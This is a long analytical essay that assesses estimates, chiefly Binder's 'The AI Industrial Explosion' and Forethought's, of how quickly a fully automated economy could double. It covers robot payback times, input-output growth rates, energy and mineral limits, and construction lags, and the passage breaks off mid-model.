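Evidence on the limits to chip production doesn't settle the dispute. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, finds that the main constraint over the next decade is the supply of skilled people, but still considers a significant expansion plausible. Binder assumes machines can already do those people's jobs, which would remove this constraint. The wait for lithography machines might also shrink if robots could help make them, but it wouldn't disappear.

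The 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power does not prove Binder right either. Although it is faster than doubling every year, part of it comes from better chip designs, and AI companies may also have taken capacity from other customers. Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, so the growth would have to come from more fabs and machines. Binder has made a good case that an automated economy could afford enough chips, but the critics have good reasons to doubt that the industry could expand that fast from where it is now. Neither side has estimated how quickly ASML and its suppliers could double their output with unlimited money and robot labour.

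## How fast fully automated industry could copy itself

Estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow assume that machines can already do every job, including mining, construction and repairing other machines. Most give a doubling time of ten months to two years with present technology. The American economy now takes decades to double its physical output.

The difference is so large because factories in such an economy could make workers as well as machines. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating only research might not. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says that economists who expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and accepts that they may be right.

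Automation may not have to be quite complete. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more people. But the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest to learn, so a former warehouse worker might not be much help with them.

### How quickly a robot pays for itself

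A robot's payback time is how long it takes to do work worth its purchase price. Forethought starts with an American manual labourer who earns about $40,000 a year. It assumes that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work three times as many hours and get twice as much done per hour. The robot's work would then be worth about $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in about five months.

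In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the robot does work worth $30 an hour, every hour of the year, or about $260,000 a year. It costs $30,000, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. The two estimates of the value of the robot's work are close, so nearly all of the difference in payback time comes from the robot's price. Forethought uses a rough current cost, while Binder assumes mass production.

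A robot can do $30 of work in an hour only if it has tools, materials, electricity and a building to work in. A second robot would need all of these too, so robots wouldn't necessarily be able to double every six weeks. On Binder's figures, the United States has about $200,000 of such capital for each worker. A robot and this much capital would cost $230,000, and the robot would need more than ten months to pay for both. This estimate is rough because it ignores the value that the other equipment adds.

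Forethought gives two more reasons the doubling time would be longer than the payback time. First, the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a company normally spreads that cost over ten years of production, but the number of factories has to double in one year, this part of the price rises tenfold. Second, doubling every five months would mean building factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive if it were possible at all.

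Forethought thinks these problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years. By then a robot would have earned almost five times its price, which should be enough to cover the extra cost of the factories. Forethought therefore raises its estimate from five months to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to a year or less, because AI could cheaply do the design and management that might make up half the cost of a robot today.

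### Comparing capital with yearly output

Forethought puts more weight on a method that includes the factories from the start. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it in new machines and buildings, it could in principle produce its own replacement in a year. For American manufacturing, Forethought reports $2.6 billion of value added in 2022 from $5.4 billion of physical capital.

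Both figures must be in trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment* reports $124.5 billion of investment in manufacturing buildings alone that year. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* puts all private fixed assets in the country at $66.4 trillion, and $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 8% of that. The wrong unit doesn't affect the ratio, which gives a doubling time of about two years.

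The two-year doubling time also depends on output staying constant while the new capital accumulates. If each new machine started work at once, capital would grow at 0.48 a year and double in 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital also wore out each year, it would double in 1.7 years.

Forethought then makes several adjustments. The ratio leaves out labour, which is roughly half the cost of producing capital, but automated factories could make up for this by running day and night. Forethought also thinks very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Its adjusted estimate is a year or less, as with the first method.

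Its summary table gives a doubling time of about a year for both methods (with both ratios printed upside down), but according to the end of the appendix, the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The longer estimate seems safer, because the shorter one relies on a guess about how much better AI managers would be.

Forethought also points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. This is weak evidence, because those industries could draw workers, materials and machines from a much larger economy, whereas an economy copying all of its industry would have no outside source of them.

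The ratio of capital to output has a similar weakness. The $5.4 trillion doesn't include the mines, power plants and railways that supply manufacturers with ore, electricity and transport. Much of what manufacturers make, such as food and clothing, also can't be used to build a factory.

### How input-output tables give a growth rate

Binder's method includes these other sectors. The US government surveys businesses every five years about what they buy and from whom, and combines the answers into input-output tables. One entry might give the value of the aluminium that goes into each dollar of aircraft. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder uses the latest detailed set, for 2017, to divide the economy into 398 sectors.

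Suppose that nobody consumes anything and the economy reinvests all its output. Each sector then has to make enough to cover the inputs that every sector uses up, the capital that wears out, and the new capital needed for growth. In symbols:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each sector's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of a sector's output, A gives the inputs used up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital the sector must have. The self-reproduction rate is the highest g that any mix of sectors can sustain. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate.

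For example, suppose an economy makes only two products, machines and steel. Making $1 of machines a year requires $1 of installed machines and uses up $0.50 of steel. Making $1 of steel a year requires $2 of installed machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and labour is free.

If this economy has $200 of machines, half in steelworks and half in machine shops, the steelworks make $50 of steel a year. The machine shops use all of it to make $100 of new machines. Of these, $20 replace worn-out machines and $80 add to the stock, so the stock grows at a rate of 40% a year and doubles in about 21 months.

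A different mix of sectors would grow more slowly. With $150 of machines in steelworks and $50 in machine shops, there would be plenty of steel, but the machine shops could make only $50 of machines a year. After replacements, the stock would grow by $30, or 15%. The self-reproduction rate therefore applies to an economy that already has the right mix, which today's economy lacks.

Running the machines for more hours also speeds up growth considerably. If both sectors worked twice as many hours, the original $200 of machines would make $200 of new ones a year. If wear depended only on age, $20 would still go on replacements, and growth would rise from 40% to 90%. Binder assumes that wear depends only on age, but estimates that if it rose in line with use, the growth rate with round-the-clock running would be only about 2.5 percentage points lower.

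### The results for American industry

Binder models the replacement of workers by adding robots and computing to what each sector needs, though replacing office workers takes only computing. A $30,000 robot that runs all year works as many hours as about four people, so it costs roughly $7,500 per worker replaced. Computing adds about $3,300 per worker. Together they equal only about 5% of the $200,000 of other capital per worker.

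The table gives the self-reproduction rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, per year, before any allowance for construction time.

| How long equipment runs | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
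| Every hour of the week, with no stoppages | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

A rate of 0.79 means a doubling time of about ten and a half months. Binder expects an automated economy to run its equipment somewhere between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, but machines would still have to cool down and cutting tools would still wear out.

Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but the table doesn't really support this. At ten times the cost, the growth rate for round-the-clock running falls by more than 40%, and the doubling time rises to 18 months, though that is still extremely fast compared with any economy today. A tenfold error is quite possible for computing, because the estimate of how much is needed to match a human brain is so uncertain.

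The results for other rich countries are similar. Using less detailed tables and assuming free labour, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. This range excludes Britain and Ireland, where data problems produced much higher figures. The comparison does not include China, which makes most of the world's humanoids.

All three methods suggest roughly a year, but they are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing capital with output, and both calculations use data from the same government agency. They also share the assumption that robots can run existing equipment at least as well as people do.

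### Can tables from 2017 describe an automated economy?

The 2017 tables describe factories with human workers, and a robot economy would work differently in many ways. Binder argues that this makes the estimate too low. American companies chose their methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought durable machines that save labour. In an economy with cheap robots and a great need for capital, companies would prefer less durable machines that need more labour.

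Binder later recalculated the rate with production methods that suit robots better. The safest change removes whatever exists only for people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Binder also assumes that AI managers would bring average factories closer to the best ones. The top tenth of American plants get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes AI could remove roughly a third of the variation between plants.

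Equipment could also be built to cost less and wear out sooner, which would be better if the economy doubled every year. The economy would then grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine's output would hardly matter for nearly all of that time.

Factories could also use more labour and fewer machines. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a person's work for about 8% of the current wage. A steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers might then be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. The self-reproduction rate calculated from American tables has more than halved since 1947 because companies have replaced workers with equipment.

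With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Some of the inputs are weak. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make products that Binder could compare with older ones, and the limits on how cheap each kind of equipment could become are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. An automated economy could probably improve on the 2017 methods, but by how much is much less certain.

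Tables can also make expansion look too easy, because they show what a chip plant buys and owns but not whether the industry could build a hundred more plants. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, which draws on more than three years of work with AI in chip plants, suggests that AGI would raise annual growth in advanced chip output only from 14% to about 17% or 18%. That estimate is admittedly a guess, and it applies to today's industry rather than one that already has the ideal mix of suppliers.

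Some evidence suggests that the tables are reliable over short periods. Binder notes that in 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But no country has collected data under conditions like those in Binder's fastest-growing economy, where machinery has 16 times its present share of output and primary metals 11 times.

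### Minerals, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would force miners to use worse deposits, which take more equipment per tonne of metal. To estimate how much this would slow growth, Binder recalculates the 0.79 rate assuming that mining needs more capital. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, the rate would only fall to 0.75, because mining these metals is a small part of the economy.

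Copper is probably the most important of them. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy five times the present size, miners would be using ore with about 0.25% copper and would need twice as much capital per tonne. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper they use with aluminium, which is far more abundant but makes motors and transformers bulkier.

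Oil is a much more serious problem. The world has extracted nearly 1,600 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building enough capital to double the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way, and that a fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Oil would therefore run short during the second doubling, which could be within two years at Binder's growth rate.

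Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate. Industry could instead run on electricity from other sources. Binder recalculates the growth rate for an economy with only one source of power, using costs projected for 2030.

| Source of energy | Self-reproduction rate per year | Doubling time |
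|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Solar with no storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |

A real electricity system would also need transmission lines, backup and more than four hours of storage to run factories overnight. Binder's summary allows for poorer ores and the switch from fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining needs, which gives a rate of 0.70. That looks too optimistic, because it is about the same as the rate for solar power with no storage.

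The choice of energy matters even more with better production methods. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with an economy without the capital that only people use, and finds a rate of 1.15 a year with present energy sources, but only 0.48 with electricity from today's solar panels. Binder's range of 1 to 2 a year doesn't account for this drop, so reaching that range would take either a great deal of fossil fuel or much better solar power.

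Solar power slows growth because panels take a long time to produce the energy that went into making them. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. The growth rate of an economy that runs on solar panels can't exceed one divided by the payback time. In Binder's solar economy, electricity generation has a payback time of about 1.6 years, including the whole supply chain, so growth can't exceed 0.64 a year even if nothing else used energy.

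Much of a modern solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder describes a replacement that would last only one year and look more like the plastic sheets farmers lay over soil. Machines would roll it out and staple it to the ground. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. After accounting for the factories that make it and the time they take to build, Binder estimates that the power supply could double in about 16 days.

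Nobody has built this system. The solar cells are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. The sixteen-day limit also applies only to energy. Binder calculates that if energy were free, the rest of the economy could grow at a rate of only about 1.5 a year with present methods, because machine tools and steel would limit it. Production of robots and chips might be harder to speed up than production of machine tools or steel, because their supply chains are much longer.

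### How much people would consume

The self-reproduction rate is for an economy that makes machines, metals and power plants for its own expansion, where the buyers are investors who want more capacity. This demand is a reply to the common objection that the economy can't double every year because nobody would want to buy so much. But whether investors would keep investing depends partly on what people eventually want from the factories.

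Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least three or four doublings. After that, growth would depend on new products, military spending or some other reason to build. A lack of consumer demand is therefore unlikely to stop the first few doublings, but it could limit later ones.

Consumption also slows growth directly, because people can't reinvest what they consume. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double in about 20 months instead of about ten, and that its supply of consumer goods would double just as fast.

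To estimate how much people would choose to save, Binder uses a standard model in which they weigh consumption now against more consumption later. The growth rate is then

g = (r − ρ)/η

where r is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is how much people discount the future each year, and η is how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as they get richer. Binder's results correspond to ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. With r = 0.79, growth would be 0.46 a year and people would reinvest 58% of output. If r is also reduced for dearer mining and construction lags, growth falls to 0.32 and the doubling time rises to 2.2 years.

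Competition between countries could push saving higher. If two countries start out equal, with a self-reproduction rate of 0.8, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have more than twice the other's output after two years. A government that feared its rival might want to avoid falling that far behind. Voters might still want to consume more, and countries might agree to limit the race, though Binder doubts that such an agreement would last.

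Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says Binder has shown that this kind of growth is possible but very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables can give the highest rate that a set of production methods allows but contain nothing about what governments, investors and voters would choose.

### Why growth might speed up

With fixed technology and no shortages, the doubling time stays the same. If producers can make robots and other capital with half the effort, the growth rate doubles. Companies usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Economists describe this with learning curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it has been made.

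Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The figure is about three for the whole economy, 1 to 2.5 for various hardware, and 2 to 10 for energy industries. Computer chips under Moore's law were an exception, needing only 0.2 doublings. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but doesn't publish its data. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

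Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, and the next three take a year and a half. After four and a half years there are 64 times as many robots, compared with about 23 times if the doubling time had stayed at one year. The next three doublings take nine months, and the three after that take four and a half months.

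If this pattern never stopped, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so it must eventually break. Forethought suggests that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks, partly because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Animals show that physics allows such speeds, but they don't make steel or computer chips, so they are weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy could double.

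Past learning curves are also a problematic guide because they measure total cost, and much of the saving came from using less human labour. In an automated economy labour is already cheap, so growth depends mainly on how much capital it takes to make more capital. American industry has made many products cheaper since 1947, yet on Binder's figures its self-reproduction rate has more than halved. Learning could well raise that rate once companies try to save capital instead of labour, but past cost reductions don't show how fast it would rise.

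Other kinds of capital also have to get cheaper, not just robots. Forethought warns that any kind that improved more slowly and had no good substitute would slow the growth of everything else. In Binder's figures, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of the output of the fastest-growing economy, while construction makes up almost 20%. Halving the cost of robots would therefore raise growth only a little unless buildings and machinery became cheaper too.

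## What construction time does to the growth rate

The self-reproduction rate of 0.79 a year is calculated as if a new factory starts work as soon as industry has made the steel, concrete and machines for it. In practice, those goods sit on a building site for months before they produce anything. Those months matter in an economy that doubles every year, because the same goods could have gone into machines that were already making more machines. With plausible delays, Binder's automated economy takes a little over a year to double instead of ten and a half months.

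### Growth with a delay

Binder shows the effect with a very simple economy that has one kind of capital and reinvests everything it makes. Each year the capital produces new capital worth a times its own value, so without any delay it grows at rate a. Now suppose that new capital starts work only T years after the economy has committed resources to it. The amount that enters service today then depends on how much capital was at work T years ago:

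dK/dt = a K(t − T)

If capital grows steadily at rate g, the stock T years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gT). The growth rate is therefore

g = a e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay slows growth more in a faster-growing economy. The faster an economy grows, the smaller it was when it started building the capital that enters service today. With a = 0.79 and a lag of one year, the two sides are equal at a growth rate of about 0.49. At that rate, the economy was about 62% of its present size a year ago, and 62% of 0.79 is 0.49.

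The table gives the equation's solutions for a = 0.79, the rate for American industry running round the clock, and for capital twice as productive.

| Average lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate with a doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 1.58 |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 12.4 months | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14.1 months | 0.97 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17.1 months | 0.75 |
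| 2 years | 0.37 | 22.2 months | 0.54 |

When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, the growth rate is close to a, so it rises nearly in proportion to the productivity of capital. When the lag is very long, the growth rate is roughly ln(aT)/T. It then rises only with the logarithm of productivity, so even large improvements help little. At a two-year lag, doubling a raises the growth rate by 44%, and a tenfold increase raises it only to about 1.0 per year.

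Between these extremes, a 1% rise in a increases the growth rate by 1/(1 + gT)%, and a 1% cut in the lag increases it by gT/(1 + gT)%. Cutting the lag therefore has the larger effect when gT is above 1, which for a = 0.79 means an average lag of more than about 3.4 years. At a two-year lag, raising productivity by 1% still has a slightly larger effect.

The equation leaves out the need to start building replacements for worn-out capital before they are needed, which slows growth slightly. If a tenth of all capital wore out each year, the growth rate with a two-year lag would be about 0.35 instead of 0.37.

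Construction delays alone can't slow growth to near today's level. The average lag would have to be about 109 years for an economy with a = 0.79 to grow at 3% a year. Binder says that an automated economy would double in well under two years even with construction delays. The equation supports this for ordinary build times, because the average lag would have to be about 2.4 years for doubling to take two years.

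### Earlier models of the delay

Economists were already studying this kind of delay in the 1930s. In John von Neumann's 1937 growth model, every process takes one period, and longer processes are divided into several one-period stages. Michał Kalecki's *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles* (1935) used the delay between ordering equipment and receiving it to explain booms and slumps. Firms order equipment when business is good and keep ordering while they wait for it to arrive. They end up with too much capacity and cut their orders, which causes a downturn. Kalecki put the average delay at 0.6 years.

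Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), used a similar idea to explain the ups and downs of the American economy after the Second World War. A project in their model takes four quarters and uses equal resources in each. Mauro Bambi's *Endogenous Growth and Time-to-Build* (2008) added a delay to an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. The economy in that model can fluctuate before reaching steady growth.

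Binder's simple economy is an AK model in which nobody consumes anything. The economist Robin Hanson used the same kind of model without a construction delay in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, and concluded that an economy able to make substitutes for almost all its workers could plausibly double every month or so. The delay makes this much harder. If the average lag were only six weeks, capital would have to produce its own value about 22 times a year, or once every 17 days, for the economy to double every month. At Binder's rate of 0.79 times a year, capital takes about 15 months to produce its own value.

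### Why the average lag is about half the construction time

The lag in the equation is shorter than the time it takes to build a factory, because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. Suppose a factory takes a year to build and the company spends the same amount each month. The company pours the concrete foundations almost a year before the factory starts producing, but installs the last machines only a few days before. On average, it spends each dollar about six months before production starts, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses half the construction time as the lag.

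The rule works only while spending is gradual. Once a factory is complete, all of its capital sits idle while engineers test it and get it working. A factory that takes a year to build and another four months to commission has an average lag of ten months, not the eight that the rule would give for the full sixteen. A data centre's shell is idle for all of the 150 days that Epoch AI allows between a finished roof and first operation, although the equipment installed in it is idle for less time.

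The average lag also depends on when the money is spent. Most of the cost of a chip plant is in its machines, which go in near the end, so its average lag could be well under half the construction time. A dam or a nuclear plant needs a great deal of concrete early on, which makes its average lag longer relative to the construction time.

The halving rule is also less accurate for long projects, because each extra month of waiting adds more to the capital needed than the one before. For a two-year build in an economy growing at 0.5 a year, the delay multiplies the capital needed by 1.72, while the rule gives 1.65. For a four-year build at about the same growth rate, the figures are 3.0 and 2.6. The rule is therefore accurate enough for most factories but underestimates the capital needed for very slow projects.

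### Binder's estimates for American industry

Real economies have many kinds of capital, which take different amounts of time to build. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder divides capital into structures, such as factory buildings, and equipment, which covers everything else. A lag makes each kind more expensive because the economy has to commit resources before it can use the capital. Binder solves for the growth rate consistent with these higher costs.

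The official figures for the value of capital already include some of the cost of waiting. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of a factory. Binder's method adds only the extra cost of waiting at the much higher growth rate. These are the resulting annual growth rates, before accounting for more expensive mining.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
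|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

When both lags are six months, the growth rate is 0.58, almost exactly what the one-sector equation gives. When only structures take two years, growth is 0.49, well above the 0.37 the equation gives, because about half of the capital arrives without delay.

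Waiting for machinery slows growth at least as much as an equally long wait for buildings. A six-month lag for equipment alone cuts growth to 0.64, while the same lag for structures cuts it to 0.68. But equipment lags are usually much shorter. Binder thinks a few weeks to a few months is reasonable for transport, installation and commissioning.

Binder's summary uses one month for equipment and six months for structures. By the rule that these figures are half the build time, a building takes about a year, which human crews often manage already. Binder's headline growth rate therefore doesn't depend on robots building faster than people do.

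The same lags reduce growth by a larger share when equipment runs for longer hours, because growth is faster. With an allowance for more expensive mining and energy, lags reduce growth from 0.51 to 0.45 (12%) if equipment runs as it does now. If it runs round the clock, they reduce growth from 0.70 to 0.59 (16%). If machines could run every hour of the week without stopping, growth would fall from 1.20 to 0.95 (21%).

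In the third part of the series, Binder gives each sector its own delays and includes the time to make and ship materials, and extra commissioning time in 19 industries such as metals, chemicals and chips. With the fastest build times that Binder thinks robots could achieve, the growth rate is 0.68. Binder notes that this is close to the simpler model's result with a six-month lag for structures and a five-week lag for equipment, which is 0.63 in the third part and 0.66 in the first part's table.

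That comparison makes the simpler model look slightly better than it is, because its six-month lag assumes much slower construction. With a three-month lag for structures, the simpler model gives a growth rate of 0.70, so the extra detail lowers the rate by about 0.02, which is still small.

### Backlogs, permits and physical waits

Large power transformers have lead times of two to four years, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. But Binder's sector-by-sector model uses only three months, an estimate of how long a transformer takes to make.

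Leaving out the backlog makes sense for an economy that has long been growing steadily. An order waiting in a queue ties up no steel or copper, and transformer makers in such an economy would have expanded in step with their customers. Queues matter much more in the first years of rapid growth, before suppliers have caught up.

A queue can still leave other capital idle. If a finished data centre waits a year for its transformer, the building and its chips go unused for that year. Binder's model has no such mismatches because every sector grows at the same rate and suppliers deliver on time. Real companies would make mistakes, and some factories would stand idle waiting for parts, so Binder's lags are probably somewhat too short even for steady growth.

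Binder's fast scenario also removes all the time that companies spend on permits and other regulation. This assumption matters much more for some projects than for others. High-voltage lines take a long time to build because of permits, route planning, environmental reviews and lawsuits, according to Knowledge Problem. Robots could put up the towers faster, but they would not shorten the lawsuits. A government could decide to skip these steps, so whether they would slow an automated economy depends on political decisions.

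Other waits come from physics, chemistry or biology. Concrete gains strength through a chemical reaction with water, which adding robots doesn't speed up. Binder allows two weeks for precast parts to cure. Builders can keep some of this time from delaying the project by casting the parts elsewhere while they prepare the site. For drugs made by living cells, the cells need 30 to 60 days to grow.

The heat-resistant brick that lines furnaces and kilns cracks if it warms up too quickly. In the fourth part of the series, Binder allows one to two weeks to bring an aluminium smelter or a porcelain kiln up to temperature. Copper refining takes about a week because speeding it up with a higher current would leave spikes of metal on the plates. Most of these waits last days or weeks, so on their own they would not stop a robot crew from building an ordinary factory in a few months.

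Chips take longer than that, with an advanced chip taking about 90 days to make. Binder assumes that better management could make most production cycles, including this one, three times faster. That may be possible, because wafers spend much of their time waiting for a free machine. But the usual way to shorten those waits is to keep some machines idle, which conflicts with running all equipment as hard as possible.

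New chip plants also need time to raise their yield. Engineers change the process, make more wafers and see what has improved. Each test of the complete process takes as long as making a wafer, so they can run only about four tests in a row each year if a wafer takes 90 days, or twelve if it takes 30. More labour would help with the analysis, but engineers would still have to wait for the wafers to be finished.

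*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* forecasts that even if humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, total chip output would grow by only 8.4% to 9.1% a year instead of 7%. But the forecast covers only the next two or three years, when most new capacity would come from plants companies have already started, so it is weak evidence of how fast robots could build later plants.

### Could robot crews build a factory in three to six months?

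According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most factories take one to two years to build, but robot crews working day and night with better logistics could plausibly build them in three to six months. The main example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which Binder says took 168 days, or about five and a half months. If human crews have already built a car factory that fast, robots would only have to match that speed routinely.

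The example may be weaker than it looks, because Denain and Rivière say the same plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial cars. If the 168 days were working days, at five a week they would take nearly eight months. The two figures would then match, and even the record would be outside Binder's range. If they were calendar days, they covered only construction, and the plant needed more time before it could make anything.

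Robots' longer working hours are a better reason to expect faster construction. By Binder's figures, American construction work runs about 40 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so a site that never closed could get 4.2 times as much done with a crew of the same size. If labour were the only limit, a one-year project would take less than three months. If three of the twelve months were spent on waits that extra work couldn't shorten, the project would take about five months. These estimates assume that robots work as fast as people. Projects that already run several shifts would gain much less.

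*How to Build a House in One Day*, a 2023 essay by Austin Vernon, goes much further and argues that humanoids could build an ordinary house in a day. Vernon points out that most houses under construction have nobody working on them much of the time, because workers go home at night and at weekends and one trade often has to wait for another. A robot could switch from carpentry to plumbing as soon as the job required it.

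Vernon's best evidence is a competition in the early 1980s in which people built a standard house in under three hours, without prefabricating any of it. This shows that construction itself can be extremely fast. But professionals spent months planning the build, and many of the workers stood idle until the few minutes when they were needed. An economy that built hundreds of copies of the same factory could reuse the plan, so planning would be less of a problem.

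Vernon's claim that 100 robots could build most houses in a day is a little optimistic. The essay puts the labour for a house at 1,500 to 5,000 human hours. If the robots worked as fast as people without stopping, they would do 2,400 hours of work in a day, so a 5,000-hour house would take just over two days. Elsewhere in the essay Vernon considers a robot that is half as capable as a person, and 100 of those would need about four days, which is still very fast.

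The speed also depends on things robots don't control. Vernon would keep one and a half houses' worth of materials on site so that a missing or broken part didn't stop the crew. Inspectors would have to stay with the crew or watch by video, and customers would have to stop changing their minds. Factories have the same problems, but their parts are much more specialised, and few companies would pay to keep a spare transformer or industrial press at every site.

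Both arguments also assume that the robots can do the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges in its fifth part that the earlier parts took automated labour for granted. No robot crew has built a factory, so the range of three to six months is a reasonable guess at how fast good robots could build one. I trust the upper half of the range more, because it needs only a modest improvement on what the fastest human crews have done.

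For an economy that uses today's production methods, the guess about construction time has little effect on the growth rate. With a five-week lag for equipment, Binder's table gives a growth rate of 0.70 if buildings take six months, 0.66 if they take a year and 0.59 if they take two. The doubling time rises only from 12 months to 14.

Construction time matters much more for Binder's faster estimate of a doubling every four to eight months, which relies on construction at robot speed as well as better production methods. Suppose an economy grows at a rate of 1.5 a year with an average lag of ten weeks, so that it doubles every five and a half months. If all its capital took a year to build, the average lag would be six months, and the one-sector equation gives growth of about 1.1 a year, or a doubling in just over seven months. If its capital took two years to build, growth would be about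 0.86 a year and doubling would take nearly ten months.

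## The threshold at which robots outbuild humans

An automated economy could double in about a year only if machines did all the work. People often measure progress towards that point by asking when robots will build more robots than humans do. The answer depends on whether they count only assembly or all the work that goes into a robot, from mining the copper to cutting the gears. Cotra, discussing AI milestones in Planned Obsolescence, says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

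### Final assembly or all the labour

Final assembly is the easiest stage to observe, but it can be a trivial test of whether robots are building robots. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA study of self-copying factories, imagines a robot that reproduces just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. This would be very simple because somebody else would have done nearly all the work.

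Real assembly involves much more than a fuse, but it is still a small part of the work needed to make a robot. Labour makes up only 8% of the cost of making Unitree's robots, and most of the rest pays for parts and materials that other companies' workers produced. If half of the total cost eventually pays for somebody's labour, Unitree's own workers account for about a sixth of the labour in each robot, measured by cost. Even if robots took over every job in Unitree's factories, people elsewhere would still do the other five-sixths.

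By a loose definition, robots have been building robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open in November 1980, where industrial robots would make other industrial robots. Fanuc expected the plant to produce $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisors. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial Life*, wrote that factories where robots construct other robots had never existed, but their examples are the fictional factories of *I, Robot* and the play *R.U.R.*, which are very different from Fanuc's planned plant.

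It is more useful to count all the labour that goes into new robots, including the labour used to make their parts and materials. Robots reach the half-share threshold when they supply more than half of that labour. They reach the self-sustaining threshold when they could maintain or increase their numbers with no human labour.

The half-share threshold is hard to measure, partly because an hour of a robot's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. A forecaster could count the hours a person would need to do the same work, but machine tools already save so much labour that machines might have passed 50% long ago by that measure. A forecaster could instead list the jobs that people do in the robot supply chain today and track how much of that work robots take over.

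The half-share threshold also depends on whether AI software counts as robot labour. *The AI Industrial Explosion* sorts the labour relevant to a self-copying industry by type of task. More than half is work such as paperwork and coordination, which either would be unnecessary in such an industry or could be done remotely. Another 6% is operating machines like cranes, 8% is inspection and reading instruments, and 33% needs movement and manual dexterity. If software counts, the industry could pass the half-share threshold while people still did all the manual work. The self-sustaining threshold avoids both problems, because people do none of the work.

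### A simple model of robots making robots

A simple model shows how the two thresholds are related. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not a forecast. Suppose that H people make robots, and that each robot takes L worker-years of labour. Each finished robot adds as much labour to robot-making as q workers, and a fraction d of the robots wears out each year. If R is the number of robots, then

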